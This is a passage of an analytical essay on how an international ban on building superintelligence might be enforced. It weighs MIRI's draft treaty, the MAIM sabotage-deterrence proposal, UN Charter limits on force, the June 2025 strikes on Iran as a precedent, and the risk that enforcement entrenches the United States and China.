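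Other members would promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or retaliate against it. They would not have to take part, since according to MIRI, Article I obliges them only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders. This may make the treaty easier to sign, but it lets most members leave the danger and expense to one or two others.

Scher and colleagues state the threat openly, though similar agreements often don't, because they think a clear warning deters better and reduces miscalculation. The warning could also frighten governments away from signing, since a state that later withdrew would remain a possible target. But staying out offers no protection, because a state that never signed would be a possible target too.

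### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on the threat of force without a general ban. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They call a voluntary moratorium unworkable because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

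Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to superintelligence, its rivals fear that it might keep control and dominate them, or lose control and destroy everyone. Either way, they have a motive to wreck the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this about the others, so none tries to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the AI powers, without any treaty.

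To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments agree in advance on the steps between spying and military attack, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Governments would also build large data centres away from cities and promise not to fortify them. Inspections would show which sites only ran ordinary AI services and so did not need to be targets. Fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept verification, which could eventually replace the standoff, since it is not meant to last for decades.

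The nuclear comparison fails because the timing differs. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, when the project may look much like ordinary commercial training. If the state acts too early, it may attack something harmless, but if it waits for proof, the rival may already have built the system and copied it elsewhere.

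*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines a similar regime, says that early agreements against secret AI development may be critical, because without them countries may not trust each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that better surveillance and security could defeat covert sabotage and cyberattacks. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

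Hendrycks and colleagues reply that nobody could easily protect a project large enough to matter. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could interfere throughout construction. Their argument is convincing for a project with a hundred thousand chips, but much less so if better algorithms let a few hundred chips do the same work.

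The deterrence is also mutual only between states that can damage each other's projects. A small state could be a target but could not threaten anyone in return, and most middle powers would have to rely on an ally to act for them. The threat may make the United States and China cautious, but it gives neither a clear rule about what the other will tolerate.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. The two recognised exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

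Some lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack. They usually cite a test set out by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying Canadian rebels. Britain claimed self-defence, and Webster replied that the need for it had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Using force to stop a months-long training run that might lead to a dangerous system would rarely pass that test.

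The draft agreement nevertheless cites Article 51 and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action, because an AI threat could develop quickly. The middle-power agreement would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack. Members could adopt either view among themselves, but neither would bind a state that had never agreed to it. Under Article 103, the Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

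In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it expected Iraq to use for weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A looser rule that allowed strikes over a technology's possible future harm would also be hard to limit, because any government could describe a rival's data centre as a threat to humanity.

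The Security Council could lawfully authorise action against some states that refuse the ban, but in practice not against all of them. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If all five feared superintelligence, they could authorise force against a small state or a middle power that none of them protects. None of the five would vote for force against itself, and each can veto action against a friendly state.

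The Charter's ban also covers threats, which is a problem for MAIM, since an explicit threat to bomb a rival's data centre would normally be as unlawful as the bombing. The law is less settled on cyber operations that cause no physical damage. Many governments would call them a violation of sovereignty but not a use of force. A powerful state might ignore these rules, but it would find it harder to persuade allies to provide bases, share intelligence and join sanctions if they thought it was breaking the law.

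### The attacks on Iran in June 2025

Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, as does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Israel began striking nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. American aircraft joined the attacks nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain at Fordow.

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, but in July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. The attacks had almost certainly done serious damage to Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Israel also killed several leading nuclear scientists.

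The attackers could not account for the uranium that Iran had enriched. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the war began, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July, and the inspectors left. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the stock. The attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but they left the outside world knowing less about what Iran had.

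An AI project would be easier to hit because a large data centre usually stands above ground, and its owner would struggle to replace the chips if the coalition controlled the supply. But a copy of the trained model, which would fit on a few portable drives, might be the equivalent of the missing uranium. Once a copy existed, bombing the data centre would come too late. And if a strike ended inspections, the government could start again with fewer people watching.

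The war lasted twelve days and killed about a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and no major power fought on its side. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, and it could have vetoed any resolution rejecting that claim. The precedent shows that a superpower can attack a middle power's programme and delay it, but it provides very little evidence about attacking a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

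### A holdout with nuclear weapons

The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but held back even though China did not yet have a bomb. Attacking a state that already has one is much more dangerous. Britain did not risk an attack on London when it sent warships into Brazil's harbours in 1850.

Suppose a government thinks a rival's AI project has a 20 per cent chance of destroying both countries, and that a strike would carry a 10 per cent chance of an equally bad nuclear war. On these invented figures, a strike reduces the total risk only if its chance of stopping the project is above about 44 per cent.

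| Believed chance that the project destroys both countries | Chance of success a strike would need |
|---|---|
| 5% | No strike is worth the risk |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

The case for a strike, like the case for joining a ban, depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. A rival that thinks the attacker's fears are exaggerated may doubt that the attack will come and continue its project. A strike may also do no more than delay the project. If each strike delayed it by two years, a ten-year delay would take five strikes. If each strike carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be about 41 per cent.

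Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement could lead to war and think that saving humanity would justify it. Their best hope of avoiding war is a coalition that includes the United States, China and Russia and warns clearly that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. A smaller nuclear power would probably not want to defy that coalition. But if the United States or China refused to join, the coalition would not exist, and the only reasonably safe tools left would be economic pressure and negotiation.

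A race without a ban could also end in war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes war games in which teams playing states that had fallen behind often started a conflict to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because it rests on the organisers' impressions of players who had nothing real to lose. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that if governments believe the first to build superintelligence could take over the world, that belief may itself produce an arms race, and that automated weapons could make the resulting crises harder to manage. Enforcing a ban by force is the worse choice only if it is more dangerous than this race, and nobody can measure either risk well.

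### Would enforcement entrench the enforcers?

Even a peaceful ban could fix the present ranking of states in place. Under the draft, the United States and China would keep most of the world's AI chips and could go on using their best existing models, while outsiders could not buy the hardware to catch up. The two countries would also govern the treaty, decide whom to inspect and review each other's attacks.

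*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a broader council. The five permanent members of the Security Council share power with ten elected states, and most decisions need only a majority, so no single country can veto them. That should appeal more to countries like India or Brazil. But it would let other countries approve an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre over the owner's objections, and both superpowers might refuse to join on those terms.

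Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people at one company. This is a good argument against the race, but it gives a middle power no reason to trust Washington and Beijing. India refused a similar offer, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it let five states keep their weapons while forbidding them to everyone else, and India later built its own. The nuclear states had at least promised to negotiate disarmament, whereas the AI draft lets the United States and China decide when its limits end.
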